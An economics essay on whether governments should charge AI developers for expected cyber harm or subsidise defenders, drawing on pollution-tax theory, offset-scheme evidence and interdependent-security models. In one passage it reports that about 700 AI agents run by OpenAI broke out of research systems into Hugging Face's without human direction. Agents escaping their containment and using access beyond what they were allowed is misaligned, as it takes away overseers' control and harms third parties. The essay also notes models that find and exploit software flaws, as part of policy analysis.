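# Taxing expected AI harm or subsidizing AI defense: what environmental economics predicts for cyber risk

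## What problem are the two levers meant to solve?

Cyberattacks cost companies, governments and households many billions of dollars a year, and AI models now help both attackers and defenders. A government that wants to reduce this harm has two financial levers. It can charge AI developers for the cyber harm it expects their models to cause, or it can pay potential victims to defend themselves. Environmental economists have spent decades studying a similar choice between taxing pollution and paying people to protect themselves from it. Their results are an obvious starting point, but they come from settings such as factories polluting rivers, where the polluter can generally be identified and located.

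The problem begins with a skill that attackers and defenders share, finding flaws in software. A flaw, or vulnerability, is a programming mistake that lets an outsider do something the programmers never meant to allow. Once a flaw is found, an attacker can write an exploit, a small program that uses it to get in. A defender can write a patch that closes it, but everyone who runs the software has to install the patch. *Who Pays?*, Surnow's August 2026 analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, described how models such as Anthropic's Mythos can find, exploit and patch flaws with very little human oversight. These include flaws nobody knew about ("zero-days") and known ones that many users have yet to fix. Anthropic reported that large technology companies using Mythos found zero-days five to ten times faster than before, and found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities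 within a month of its release.

After the search, the attacker has the easier task, needing only one way in, while the defender has to fix the flaw and then get the fix onto every affected machine. By Surnow's figures, the gap between the public disclosure of a flaw and the first working attack shrank from 2.3 years in 2018 to 1.5 days in 2026. At that speed, even a defender's discovery can put people in danger. In October 2026, researchers used AI to find old flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites run on, which led European governments to take some of their sites offline on October 21. Howard (2026), in *PHP Security Flaws Highlight Potential Systemic Risk Aggregation for Cyber Insurers*, treated the episode as a warning to insurers, because one mistake in shared software can expose many of their customers on the same day.

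The 2026 edition of Verizon's yearly data breach study found that 31 percent of breaches began with an exploited flaw, up from 20 percent a year earlier, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR*. CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026) reports that Verizon's researchers attribute the rise more to organizations falling behind on patching than to attackers' use of AI, though they expect newer AI models to make matters worse.

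### How large are the losses?

Nobody has a good total for cyber losses. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts $20.877 billion in losses that victims reported to the bureau for 2025, up 26 percent from 2024. A survey by the industry association Bitkom puts losses in Germany alone at between €211 billion and €270.8 billion over twelve months. Germany's economy is roughly a sixth the size of America's, so the two figures cannot be measuring the same thing.

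Fraud, such as fake investment schemes, accounts for 85 percent of the losses in complaints to the FBI, and the criminal usually persuades the victim to pay without needing to break into anything. Complaints that involved AI account for $893 million, about 4 percent of the total. Recorded losses from ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, are oddly small, at just $32 million from some 3,600 complaints. The FBI warns that this figure normally leaves out lost business, wages and equipment, and that some victims report no loss at all. Surnow mentions a single law firm that paid $19 million in ransom in 2026.

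Bitkom surveys companies and includes industrial espionage and sabotage, whose costs are very hard to estimate. This year it gave its loss estimate as a range for the first time, because so many firms could no longer tell whether attackers had got in. *German Cyber Attack Losses Now Come With A Range* (Hinton, 2026) reports that the share of firms that could confirm a successful attack fell from 87 to 67 percent in a year, while the share that suspected one without proof rose from 10 to 29 percent. A charge based on cyber harm would have to rely on data like this.

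Losses are also very uneven. *Cyber Losses Run Up To 140 Times The Top Insurance Claims* (Hinton, 2026) cites a study of nearly 70,000 insurance claims, in which half of the claims by large enterprises exceeded about $283,000 and the top 2.5 percent exceeded $22 million. Claims also miss part of the damage. The risk-modeling company Cyberwrite examined 26 well-documented incidents and found full losses of up to 140 times that $22 million figure. Cyberwrite sells estimates of such losses to insurers, so it has a reason to stress the gap, but claims surely do understate full losses.

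Reuters surveyed 16 incident-response, technology and insurance firms about October 2026, which people in the industry call "Black October". Most reported steep rises in breaches, many between 30 and 100 percent, according to Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026). One Israeli firm turned away as many victims in a single day as it had from January to June. The insurance broker Marsh counted 105 incidents among its clients in the last two weeks of October, up from 48 in the last two weeks of May, according to Claims Journal's *AI Advances Coincide With Sharp Rise in Cyber Incidents, Marsh Data Shows* (2026). Two security companies in the Reuters survey, Sophos and Huntress, saw no rise over the year before. A third, Rapid7, had 41 percent more incidents but no more severe ones. Attacks have very probably increased, but it is less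 clear whether serious damage has.

In the largest single loss of that month, North Korean hackers took $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Other companies froze about $2.5 billion of it, leaving a net loss of about $3.8 billion. Roberts (2026), in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, found no evidence that AI agents directly carried out the theft, but he suspected from its speed that the thieves had used AI to improve their methods.

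### Who is involved?

A cyberattack has at least five parties: the attacker, the developer whose AI model the attacker may have used, the vendor who wrote the flawed software, the victim who ran it, and third parties who are hurt when the victim goes down. In the 2024 attack on Change Healthcare, a company that processes medical payments in the United States, the third parties included hospitals and pharmacies all over the country. They could not get paid, even though they had made none of the decisions about the company's security.

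The law currently puts most of the liability on the organization that was hacked. Government bodies sued Change Healthcare for failing to protect patients' data. After a breach of consumers' records, the credit bureau Equifax paid between $575 million and $700 million in settlements, and a court ordered it to spend at least another $1 billion on security. Software vendors have mostly avoided serious penalties. Surnow notes that no one held SolarWinds liable when attackers spread through its software in 2020. Robert Knake, a former White House cyber official, wants to change that without making vendors pay for every bug, which he thinks would end software development. In Harvard Gazette's *Time for government, business leaders to figure out AI cybersecurity regulation*, he proposes a safe harbor that would exempt vendors from liability only if they had taken certain basic precautions.

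It would be simplest to charge the attacker, who does the harm. Pollution taxes work that way, and they more or less enforce themselves. *The Instruments for Environmental Policy* (Oates and Baumol, 1975) says: "Like death, taxes have indeed proved reasonably certain." Its point is that a pollution tax doesn't depend on a zealous prosecutor, because the tax office sends the polluter a bill.

No government can make the Binance thieves pay for the harm they caused. Roberts expects the money to buy weapons for the North Korean government. The FBI traces much of the investment fraud it records to criminal organizations in Southeast Asia that use trafficked people as forced labor, and it lists state-sponsored hackers among the main threats to American infrastructure. Criminal law punishes hacking only if somebody identifies and catches the attacker, and a foreign state can make sure that nobody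 does. Any charge that a government can collect therefore has to fall on someone who made the attack easier. That could be the vendor or the victim, but this discussion is about the AI developer, which has a registered office and revenue and also sells the same model to the people defending the hospital.

A developer is much closer to the harm when its own AI agents cause it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running broke out of the company's research systems and into those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 agents took part, according to an independent assessment described in TechInformed's *OpenAI and 150 tech firms sign letter urging wider defensive AI access*. No human attacker directed them. For an incident like that, it would be clear which company to tax.

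### The economists' terms

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it. A developer deciding whether to release a model weighs its revenue against its own costs, but not against the losses of a pharmacy that cannot bill for medicines after a cyberattack. Externalities can also be good. A hospital that secures its network protects the clinics connected to it, but it will probably buy only as much security as its own losses justify. A charge on expected harm would make developers count harm to others, and a subsidy for defense would get defenders to supply more protection that benefits others.

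In principle the parties could sort this out among themselves. The economist Ronald Coase showed that people who suffer from someone else's activity can, under certain conditions, bargain their way to an efficient result, for example by paying him to do less of it. Oates and Baumol thought this plausible only for small groups, since a large and scattered set of victims finds it costly to organize and each member would rather let the others pay. Cyberattacks have millions of potential victims. (Paying the attacker to go away also exists. It is a ransom, and it has not reduced the number of attackers.)

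The standard remedy is for the government to impose a corrective charge, or Pigouvian tax, named after the British economist Arthur Pigou. The charge equals the marginal damage, which is the harm done by one more unit of the harmful activity. Suppose the next ton of waste from a factory costs the fishermen downstream $50. If the government charges $50 a ton, the factory will use whatever methods it chooses to prevent every ton it can for less than $50, and discharge the rest.

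A subsidy, unlike a tax, lowers the price of something the government wants more of. For cyber risk, the relevant kind is a defender subsidy, meaning public or donated money, tools or access that lowers a potential victim's cost of defense.

With cyber risk there is seldom a steady flow of damage to put a price on. Mostly nothing happens, and then something terrible does. Economists handle this with expected harm, which is the probability of each possible harm multiplied by its size, added up:

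expected harm = p₁ × L₁ + p₂ × L₂ + …

where each p is a yearly probability and each L is the loss that goes with it. If there is a 1 percent chance each year of an attack that costs $10 billion, the expected harm from it is 0.01 × $10 billion, or $100 million a year. In no actual year does anyone lose $100 million. On average the attack fails to come 99 years out of 100, and when it comes the loss is a hundred times the expected figure.

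This arithmetic applies to both levers. Suppose the release of a new model raises the chance of that attack from 1 percent to 1.3 percent. Expected harm rises by $30 million a year, and a corrective charge should equal that increase, not the full $130 million. The government sets this expected-harm charge in advance from an estimate, and the developer owes it whether or not the attack happens. Suppose instead that a subsidy gets the likely targets to patch faster, and the chance falls from 1 percent to 0.9 percent. That reduces expected harm by $10 million a year, so the subsidy is worth having if it costs society less than that. These probabilities are invented, and nobody knows the real ones to a tenth of a percentage point.

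### Where does policy stand?

In late 2026, policy mostly focuses on helping defenders. On August 27, more than 100 companies and organizations published an open letter, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, which argues that there is a limited window in which AI can do more for defenders than for attackers. The signatories include Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, and *100-plus companies call for ‘global surge’ in AI-powered cyber defense* (Otto, 2026) also lists Mastercard, Visa and several large security companies. The number of signatories later grew to about 150. They want governments to fund cyber defense, starting with essential services that lack the staff or money to act, and to give hospitals, water utilities and local governments access to defensive AI. They also want leading AI companies, several of which signed the letter, to provide model access, training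 and "significant funding", but the letter contains no deadlines or binding commitments.

Some help for defenders already exists. Anthropic has given selected organizations early access to Mythos through Project Glasswing, and the US government has set up a clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, where it and private companies share information about AI cyber threats. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that earlier in 2026 his company began releasing its cyber capabilities only to defenders it trusted. Other companies have since released open-weight models with cyber capabilities, which anyone can download and run outside the developer's control.

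The letter's only sentence on costs is "Impose costs on attackers," with no mention of imposing them on developers. This omission is unsurprising because many of the signatories sell AI models or security products, and some of the public money for defense would be spent on what they sell. That does not make the request wrong, but it makes the letter poor evidence that subsidies are the better lever.

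Surnow's account of American policy also mentions no charge on developers for expected cyber harm. She instead discusses liability, under which developers would pay after harm occurs. Courts have yet to settle whether a model's provider is responsible for what people do with it. Cases against OpenAI are under way, and Anthropic faced no penalty after a successful espionage campaign in 2025 that relied on its model Claude. People have proposed various taxes on AI, but these are only proposals. This doesn't rule out that a government somewhere already levies such a charge, since Surnow was writing mainly about the United States.

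Defenders are getting some help, and American developers face a legal risk of unknown size. Whether this is the right balance depends on which lever prevents more expected harm for each dollar it costs society. Economists have fairly firm views on that question for factory pollution, but AI cyber risk differs in three ways. The harm is sporadic, attackers rather than developers carry it out, and the same AI can also help defend against attacks.

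## Why does paying polluters to stop differ from charging them?

Environmental economists generally prefer taxing pollution to paying polluters an abatement subsidy for each unit of pollution they avoid. The objections to abatement subsidies may not apply to defender subsidies, which go to potential victims instead. But these objections are the main theoretical argument for taxes over subsidies, and they depend on how each policy changes the number of firms in the polluting industry.

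### The same incentive for each ton

Suppose each factory in an industry spends $100 to make 10 units of a product and emits 10 tons of pollution. For another $12, it can clean up its process and emit only 4 tons. Each ton does $5 of harm to other people, which is the marginal damage.

The cleanup saves the factory $30 in tax if the government charges $5 a ton, and earns it $30 if the government instead pays $5 for each ton avoided. Either way, the factory spends $12 and comes out $18 ahead. Kneese and Bower, who wrote an early book on the economics of water pollution, concluded that the choice between a charge and a payment made no difference to how society uses its resources, as Oates and Baumol recount.

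That is right for a factory that stays in business whatever happens. If R is its revenue, C its cost of production and cleanup, and e its emissions in tons, then

profit under the tax = R − C − 5e

profit under the subsidy = R − C + 5 × (10 − e) = profit under the tax + 50

The 10 tons are the factory's baseline, which is what the government assumes it would emit without a payment. The subsidy leaves the factory $50 better off than the tax would, however much it emits, so the extra $50 gives it no reason to change its emissions. But the $50 does give owners a reason to open a factory or keep a failing one open.

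### How entry and exit break the symmetry

Suppose customers buy Q = 200 − 10P units at a price of P dollars, and anyone who sees a profit can build another identical factory. With no policy, competition pushes the price down to the production cost of $10 a unit. Customers then buy 100 units from 10 factories, which together emit 100 tons.

Now the government introduces the tax. Every factory cleans up, and its costs rise to $132: $100 for production, $12 for cleanup and $20 in tax on the 4 tons that remain. At first all 10 factories are still running, total emissions are 40 tons, and each factory loses $32 because the price is still $10. Some of them close. As supply shrinks the price rises, and the closures stop when it reaches $13.20. Customers then buy 68 units, enough to support 6.8 factories, which emit 27.2 tons. (With ten times as many customers there would be 68 factories, so the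 fraction is harmless.)

With the subsidy, every factory also cleans up, and at first total emissions are again 40 tons. But each factory's costs are now $100 plus $12 minus the $30 payment, or $82, so at the old price it makes a profit of $18. Newcomers seeking the same profit build more factories until the price falls to $8.20. At that price, customers buy 118 units from 11.8 factories, which emit 47.2 tons in total.

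| Policy | Price per unit | Factories | Tons emitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10.00 | 10 | 100 |
| Tax of $5 a ton | $13.20 | 6.8 | 27.2 |
| Legal limit of 4 tons per factory | $11.20 | 8.8 | 35.2 |
| Subsidy of $5 per ton avoided | $8.20 | 11.8 | 47.2 |

Here the tax strikes the right balance between cutting emissions and making a product people want. Each unit costs society $13.20, including $2 of harm from the remaining emissions, and under the tax customers pay exactly that. Under the subsidy they pay $8.20 a unit and buy 50 more units, which wastes $125 because those units are worth less to them than the $13.20 each one costs society. The subsidy is still better than doing nothing. Leaving aside the cost of raising public money, society gains about $106 from the subsidy and $231 from the tax.

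Spulber (1985), in *Effluent Regulation and Long-Run Optimality*, proved the general version of this result for the tax. He assumed that firms enter until nobody can make a profit by entering, which gives a zero-profit condition:

revenue − cost of inputs − fixed cost − (tax rate × emissions) = 0

In the example, that is $132 − $112 − $20 = 0, where the $112 covers inputs, fixed cost and cleanup. Spulber showed that if the tax rate equals marginal damage at the socially best level of pollution, free entry produces the right number of firms, each of the right size and using the right mix of inputs. An entrant has to earn enough to cover the harm it does, and if it can't, society is better off without it. The tax has to fall on emissions, because a tax on output would give a factory no reason to clean up.

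The legal limit in the table shows that part of the tax's effect comes from charging for the *remaining* pollution. Under the limit, each factory cleans up as much as it would under the tax, but it pays nothing for its last $20 of harm. Spulber proved that such a limit lets too many firms enter the industry, even when all firms are identical, because each firm can pollute up to the limit for free. The subsidy goes further by paying the factory as well.

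A government could correct the subsidy by charging every factory a flat $50 a year to operate, while still paying for each ton avoided. The $50 advantage would disappear and the industry would shrink to 6.8 factories, as under the tax. Nault (1996), in *Equivalence of Taxes and Subsidies in the Control of Production Externalities*, studied a more realistic industry, where older and newer factories have different costs. He found conditions under which the right combination of a fixed amount per firm and a payment per unit can match a tax on two targets at once, such as total output and total damage.

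Another fix is to pay only the factories that already exist. The subsidy then attracts no newcomers, the price stays at $10, and the original 10 factories emit 40 tons. This keeps the industry from growing, but it doesn't cause the closures that the tax would.

### When does a subsidy raise total emissions?

Oates and Baumol thought in 1975 that a subsidy could plausibly leave an industry emitting more than if the government had done nothing. In a later book they called this "apt" to happen. In the example it doesn't come close to happening, as emissions fall by more than half. The general condition is that total emissions rise if

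(emissions per unit after ÷ before) × (output after ÷ before) > 1

In the example, this is 0.40 × 1.18, or about 0.47. Output would have to reach 250 units to bring emissions back to 100 tons, and these customers wouldn't take more than 200 even if the product were free.

The result changes if cleanup achieves little and customers are sensitive to price. Suppose a factory can cut its emissions only from 10 tons to 9, at a cost of $1. The subsidy pays it $5, so its costs fall by $4 and the price drops to $9.60. If demand is now Q = 400 − 30P, sales rise from 100 units to 112. Emissions per unit fall to 90 percent of their earlier level, but output rises to 112 percent, so total emissions increase from 100 tons to 100.8 (0.90 × 1.12 = 1.008). This happens even though every factory is cleaner and the government has paid out $56.

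*When subsidies for pollution abatement increase total emissions* (Kohn 1992) begins with an even simpler case, in which a firm has no cleanup technology and can emit less only by producing less. Emissions per unit then never fall, so any growth in output raises total emissions. Kohn uses Stuart Mestelman's explanation of how output can grow even though the government pays every firm to cut back. If the product's price ended up higher than before, some firms would turn down the subsidy, return to full production and make a profit. The price therefore has to end up lower, so customers buy more, and a larger number of smaller firms supplies them.

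In Mestelman's own simulations, total emissions rose in some cases and fell in others. They fell when firms became cleaner as they shrank, or when new firms had to compete for scarce managers and drove up their pay, which discouraged further entry. Kohn added that cleanup technology could also make total emissions fall. It therefore looks too strong to say in general that subsidies are "apt" to raise total emissions. An increase is a real danger where cleanup removes only a small part of the pollution, but unlikely where it removes most of it.

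Ethanol may meet the condition. Subsidies for low-carbon fuels lead people to switch from dirtier fuels, but they also make energy cheaper, so people use more of it. If the subsidized fuel is only slightly cleaner, the extra use can outweigh the gain from switching. Using figures for the United States, Hutchinson, Kennedy and Martinez (2011) found in *Subsidies for the Production of Cleaner Energy* that an ethanol subsidy would probably raise carbon emissions under most plausible assumptions.

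Each of these calculations covers only one market. The extra factories use workers and materials that would otherwise have gone to other industries, possibly dirtier ones. Kelly (2009), in *Subsidies to Industry and the Environment*, showed that the effect on the whole economy's pollution depends on where those resources would have gone. He also found that, under general conditions, industrial subsidies lead an economy to accumulate too much capital, which raises emissions in the long run even if emissions fall at first.

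Governments keep considering abatement subsidies partly because polluters resist them less than taxes. Baumol and Oates (1988), in *Taxes versus subsidies*, compared a polluter asking for public money to a robber who wants his victims to pay him to stop robbing. They admitted that some cases are awkward, such as a factory built far from any town that now has houses all around it, but thought economists had made too much of them. Kohn notes that, in practice, a subsidy may be the best option left if a legislature won't pass a tax or if enforcement is very costly.

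### What changes when there are only a few large firms?

Spulber's result holds for small firms, each of which has almost no effect on marginal damage, but a large entrant can raise it a lot. Suppose small factories already emit 20 tons and one more ton would do $2 of harm. A large newcomer would add 30 tons, and the harm from each additional ton would rise steadily to $8. The newcomer's emissions would do $5 of harm per ton on average, or $150 in total, but it would pay $240 under a tax set at the new marginal damage of $8. If it expected to earn $200 before tax, the tax would keep it out, even though society would gain $50 from its arrival.

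Spulber describes a remedy that makes the newcomer's total bill equal to the harm it adds, while still charging $8 for its last ton. The government could do that here by collecting $8 a ton and refunding a fixed $90. When factories are small, total tax payments can also exceed total harm, but no single entrant pays noticeably more than the harm it adds. Spulber treats the surplus as rent for a scarce resource, much like the rent on land.

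A few very large companies develop the most capable AI models, so the small-firm result does not apply to them directly. A flat charge would be too high for such a company if each new developer added more expected harm than the one before, but nobody has established that this happens. Each new developer could just as easily add less. If attackers can already use one model that is good at finding software flaws, a second, equally good one may add little. A charge equal to marginal damage could then be close to zero for both developers, even though their models together make a great deal of harm possible. In that case the flat charge would collect too little, and a refund would increase the shortfall.

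The rate would also need frequent revision. Bohm and Russell (1985), in *Comparative Analysis of Alternative Policy Instruments*, point out that the same charge stays optimal after a new polluter arrives only if the arrival doesn't change marginal damage. Otherwise the agency has to recalculate, and if it sets a separate charge for each polluter, every recalculation is another opportunity for political pressure. One arrival among thousands of factories hardly matters, but when there are only a handful of AI developers, a single important release could make the old rate wrong.

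Oates and Baumol had a different worry about large firms, which was that a company with little competition might pass the tax on to its customers and go on polluting. Their example was the American car industry, where they thought legal emission standards might do more than a tax to change engine design. They called it "a difficult case to evaluate", and the argument has a gap, because a company that can save $30 by spending $12 should want to do so whether or not it has competitors. The worry makes sense only if the managers of a dominant company care about something other than costs. That may well be true of an AI developer racing to release a model before its rivals, but it is not a reason to expect every large developer to ignore a charge.

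Having few firms could also make the choice between tax and subsidy matter less. Kohn (1996), in *An additive tax and subsidy for controlling automobile pollution*, considered an economy in which every household owns a car. Households don't enter or leave in response to profits, so a tax on their emissions and an equal subsidy for avoiding them have the same effect. Any mixture of the two works equally well if the rates add up to marginal damage. With marginal damage of $5, for instance, the government could charge $2 for each unit emitted and pay $3 for each unit avoided. The result extends to households that take the bus or share a car, but only if they receive the subsidy too. Otherwise, some would presumably have a reason to buy a car to be paid for driving it less.

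If the same few AI developers would stay in business under either policy, and no others could enter the market, the choice would mainly determine whether developers or taxpayers pay. The group of developers might stay roughly the same for a year or two, but this is unlikely to last because other companies have already released open-weight models with cyber capabilities. Paying developers to make their models safer would give more companies a reason to build such models, unless the government paid only those already in the market.

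### What happened when polluters were paid to destroy HFC-23?

The best-known test of paying polluters involves HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas that is an unwanted by-product of making the refrigerant HCFC-22. Under the Clean Development Mechanism, a United Nations program, factories in developing countries could earn credits by destroying the gas. They sold the credits to polluters in rich countries, who could then emit more. Munnings, Leard and Bento (2016), in *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects*, report that the program issued 19 of these projects credits for the equivalent of 540 million tons of carbon dioxide between February 2006 and July 2015.

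The payments were far larger than the costs. Destroying one ton of HFC-23 earned 11,700 credits, because the rules treated it as equal to 11,700 tons of carbon dioxide. The furnace needed to destroy it cost about $13.6 million to install and $35,000 a year to run. The 12 factories that Munnings and colleagues studied, 11 of them in China, each expected to earn between 2.1 and 10.4 million credits a year. At €20 a credit, roughly the price of similar Russian credits in 2008, those would be worth between €42 million and €208 million a year. Because the margins were so large, the Chinese government took 65 percent of the revenue, and every eligible factory still joined.

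These profits did not attract the new factories that the theory predicts, at least not directly, because the program accepted only factories that had operated for at least three years of the pre-2005 period it used to set baselines. Munnings and colleagues say the popular belief that the payments led companies to build new factories is wrong. Extra production by the participating factories could not have canceled out the cleanup either. The furnaces destroyed more than 99.996 percent of the gas in tests, so output would have had to grow about 25,000-fold.

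The problem was the baseline. The program was announced in 2003, but its regulators based each factory's baseline on records that ran through 2004, so managers had a year or more to raise it by producing extra HFC-23. Earlier research that Munnings and colleagues cite found that factories did this, either by making more refrigerant or by letting the process run less cleanly. Another study found a factory that sharply cut or stopped production once it could earn no more credits for the period, apparently because it was making refrigerant mainly to earn them.

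Other mistakes meant that factories destroyed a lot of gas without receiving credit for it. Regulators calculated each baseline from the lowest waste rate they had observed at the factory, never assumed a rate above 3 percent, and kept the baseline fixed while the industry grew. Munnings and colleagues estimate that the uncredited reductions roughly balanced the undeserved credits, so the projects had little net effect on global emissions once buyers had used the credits.

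This estimate depends on what the factories would have emitted without the program, which nobody can observe. In one of its three scenarios, emissions in developing countries fall by almost half between 2002 and 2013, and in another they nearly triple. The estimate usefully corrects the view that the whole scheme was a fraud, but it is much less certain than the furnace's efficiency.

Atmospheric measurements provide a check that doesn't rely on what factories report. Stanley, Say and colleagues (2020), in *Increase in global emissions of HFC-23 despite near-total expected reductions*, used data from five remote stations to estimate global emissions. Emissions fell from 13,300 tons in 2006 to 9,600 in 2009, partly because of the payments and partly because of cuts in developed countries. As the payments ended, emissions rose again, to 14,500 tons in 2014.

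China and India then reported that they were eliminating the gas without the credits, and global emissions should have dropped to 2,400 tons by 2017. Measured emissions that year were about 12,500 tons higher, and in 2018 they reached a record 15,900 tons. Either the reported cuts never fully happened or somebody was secretly making large amounts of HCFC-22. The subsidy reduced pollution while it lasted, but it was very expensive for the reduction it achieved, and much of the benefit was lost when the payments ended.

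### Did other payments go wrong?

The problem was worse at factories in Russia under a sister program, Joint Implementation. According to Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases* (2015), Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss found that two plants produced far more waste gas once they could earn credits for destroying it, with no matching increase in useful products. At one plant, waste sulfur hexafluoride, another powerful greenhouse gas, had equaled 2 percent of the useful gas the plant made, but between 2008 and 2010 it equaled 16.9 percent. Schneider estimated that the Russian plants received 28 million to 33 million too many credits. Host countries could choose whether to request international oversight, and only 3 percent of the program's credits came from projects that had it.

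These plants made more pollution so that someone would pay them to remove it, which defeated the purpose of the payment even without new competitors or lower prices. A factory can't profit this way under a tax, because every extra ton of pollution raises its bill.

*Firm Selection and Growth in Carbon Offset Markets* (Chen, Ryan and Xu, 2025), a larger study, found something closer to the growth that Baumol and Oates had in mind. It compared Chinese manufacturers that sold credits under the Clean Development Mechanism with similar firms that did not. The sellers' emissions rose by 49 percent after they started their projects. The firms had predicted a fall of about 20 percent, according to the paper's 2024 draft. Emissions per dollar of output stayed flat, so the whole increase came from growth in output.

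By the 2025 estimates, 35 of the 49 points reflect which firms took part, since companies that were about to expand were more likely to propose a project. The projects themselves caused the other 14. Many of them made production more efficient, which lowered costs and encouraged the firms to produce more. This is growth by existing firms rather than entry by new ones, but it has the same effect on total emissions. Chen and colleagues calculate that the damage from the extra emissions was four times as large as the private gains from trading the credits.

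Money can be poorly spent even on projects that are clearly clean. Calel et al. (2025), in *Do Carbon Offsets really offset carbon?*, studied more than 1,000 wind farms in India and estimated that at least 52 percent of the approved credits went to projects that companies would very likely have built anyway.

Unlike an ordinary subsidy, each credit in these schemes allowed its buyer to emit another ton, so a false reduction in one country became a real increase in another. If a government paid AI developers directly for reducing misuse of their models, a false claim would waste public money without giving anyone else permission to do harm. But the baseline problem would probably be worse than it was for the refrigerant factories. Inspectors could weigh the HFC-23 going into a furnace, whereas the harm that a model would have done without its safeguards is a guess, and the developer is in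 the best position to skew it. A developer that expected a payment for every malicious request it blocked might even profit from releasing a model that attracted many of them.

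## Is paying defenders like paying polluters?

Some factories that earned credits for destroying HFC-23, a gas they made themselves, made extra to earn more. A hospital paid to secure its network doesn't produce the attacks, so it can't increase them to get more money. The payment doesn't make hacking more profitable either, so it can't attract new attackers the way an abatement subsidy can attract new factories. The standard objection to paying polluters therefore doesn't apply, at least as long as the money goes to potential victims. Economists have other objections to paying victims, which depend on how one party's defense affects everyone else.

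### Do victims need a subsidy?

Coase (1960) argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* that the problem of pollution is "of a reciprocal nature", because restraining a factory to protect its neighbors from smoke harms the factory's owner. He thought the aim should be to avoid the more serious harm, whoever suffers it. We don't need to count a hacker's lost ransom as a harm, but the argument applies to AI developers, because restricting a model that helps hackers also takes it away from honest programmers and from people defending against attacks.

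Sometimes the victim can prevent the harm more cheaply than anyone else. Suppose a rancher's cattle trample $150 worth of a farmer's crops, and a fence would cost the rancher $100 but the farmer only $60. The farmer is then the least-cost avoider, and society does best if he builds the fence, whoever pays for it. Dourado (2012), in *Is There a Cybersecurity Market Failure?*, points out that a regulator may not know who the least-cost avoider is, and that this party has little reason to volunteer. In cybersecurity, the least-cost avoider may also have no money. For example, a small clinic may be the only party that can patch its own machines, and a subsidy lets the government pay for that work.

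But the clinic may not need the subsidy. *Environmental Economics* (Cropper and Oates, 1992) sets out the standard model, in which a victim of pollution gets the whole benefit of its own defenses. A household buys air filters until another dollar spent on them brings less than a dollar of relief, which is also the right amount for society. The polluter should pay for the damage, but victims should not be compensated according to how much damage they suffer. Suppose a company expects to suffer $150 of damage and could prevent it for $100. If someone promises to cover the damage, the company has no reason to spend the $100, and society ends up $50 worse off.

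A defender subsidy has the opposite effect from compensation. It lowers the price of defense, so victims buy too much when the benefits are purely private. If a $100 defense saves its owner $70 and does nothing for anyone else, it isn't worth buying. But if the government pays half, the owner gains $20 by buying it, and society as a whole loses $30.

Baumol and Oates originally made an exception to the rule against compensating victims. In a 1975 book, they argued that victims should be paid when pollution that reaches one person can no longer reach another, as with acid rain. Freeman (1984), in *Depletable Externalities and Pigouvian Taxation*, traced this to a mistake in their model, which let victims choose how much pollution to accept and so needed a payment to persuade them to accept the right amount. Real victims can't choose where the rain falls. They can put lime on their gardens,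 but this doesn't divert the rain to their neighbors. Cyber defense is a harder case because it sometimes diverts an attack to another target.

Freeman also notes that victims' defenses change the right tax on the polluter. If a victim can avoid a $150 loss by spending $100, the pollution costs society $100. The tax and the defenses therefore depend on each other, which can lead a government to set the wrong tax. Suppose smoke would cost a laundry $300 a year. The factory could filter the smoke for $200 a year, or the laundry could dry its clothes indoors for $250. Once the laundry has moved indoors, the smoke does no damage, so a tax based on current damage is zero and the factory never buys the cheaper filter. This interaction can produce several outcomes that each look better than any small change from them. Cropper and Oates credit work on it to Hirofumi Shibata and Steven Winrich, and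 to Oates's *The Regulation of Externalities* (1983). An AI charge could go wrong in the same way. If companies have already spent heavily to make up for weak safeguards in AI models, measured harm will be low, and a charge based on it would be low too.

### Two ways to spend $100

Victims buy the right amount of defense only if their defense affects nobody else. Imagine two companies that can each spend $100 on security. At the first, the spending cuts the company's own expected losses by $150, but attackers turn to less protected companies, whose expected losses rise by $90. The company gains $50, but society loses $40. This shift of attacks to less protected targets is called displacement. At the second, the spending would save the company only $60, but it would also save others $90, because attackers could no longer use the company's systems to reach them. This benefit to others is called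 spillover protection. Society would gain $50, but the company doesn't spend the money because it would lose $40.

| What $100 of defense does | Saves the owner | Saves others | Owner's net gain | Society's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts attacks to others | $150 | −$90 | $50 | −$40 |
| Mostly protects others | $60 | $90 | −$40 | $50 |
| Protects both, and pays for itself | $150 | $90 | $50 | $140 |
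| Protects only the owner | $150 | $0 | $50 | $50 |

Only the defense in the second row deserves a subsidy. The one in the third row does society the most good, but the owner will buy it anyway, so a subsidy would have no additionality, meaning that it would pay for something that was going to happen without it. If a defense costs c, saves its owner b and saves others s, a subsidy can improve matters only if

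b < c < b + s

In the second row this is 60 < 100 < 150, so a payment of slightly more than $40 is enough to change the owner's mind. A payment of $90, equal to the benefit to others, would also work but would cost the government more.

The textbook remedy for the defense in the first row is to charge the company $90 for protecting itself, which no government is likely to do. A subsidy would make things worse because more companies would buy the same defense. In practice, the sign of s is hard to determine because it depends on how attackers behave, which no one can learn from a company's accounts.

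### When one company's safety depends on its neighbors

Spillovers can also change how much a company's own defense is worth to it. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) begins with airlines, which could screen the bags they checked in but generally didn't screen bags that arrived from other airlines. The bomb that destroyed a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie, Scotland, in 1988 had started its journey in Malta and passed through Frankfurt and London.

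In their example, each of two airlines has a 20 percent chance of losing $1,000 to a bomb in its own baggage, and a 10 percent chance of losing $1,000 to one from the other airline. Screening costs $185 and removes only the first risk. If the other airline screens its bags, screening saves an expected $200 and is worth buying. If the other airline doesn't, screening saves only $180, because a bomb from the other airline might destroy the plane anyway. Both airlines can therefore end up not screening, with an expected loss of $280 each, even though each would pay only $185 if both screened.

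A subsidy of just over $5 each would get both to screen. Once both are screening, neither has a reason to stop, so the payments could end. Kunreuther and Heal observe that a fine of the same size would have the same effect and that nobody would have to pay it, whereas the government has to pay the subsidy.

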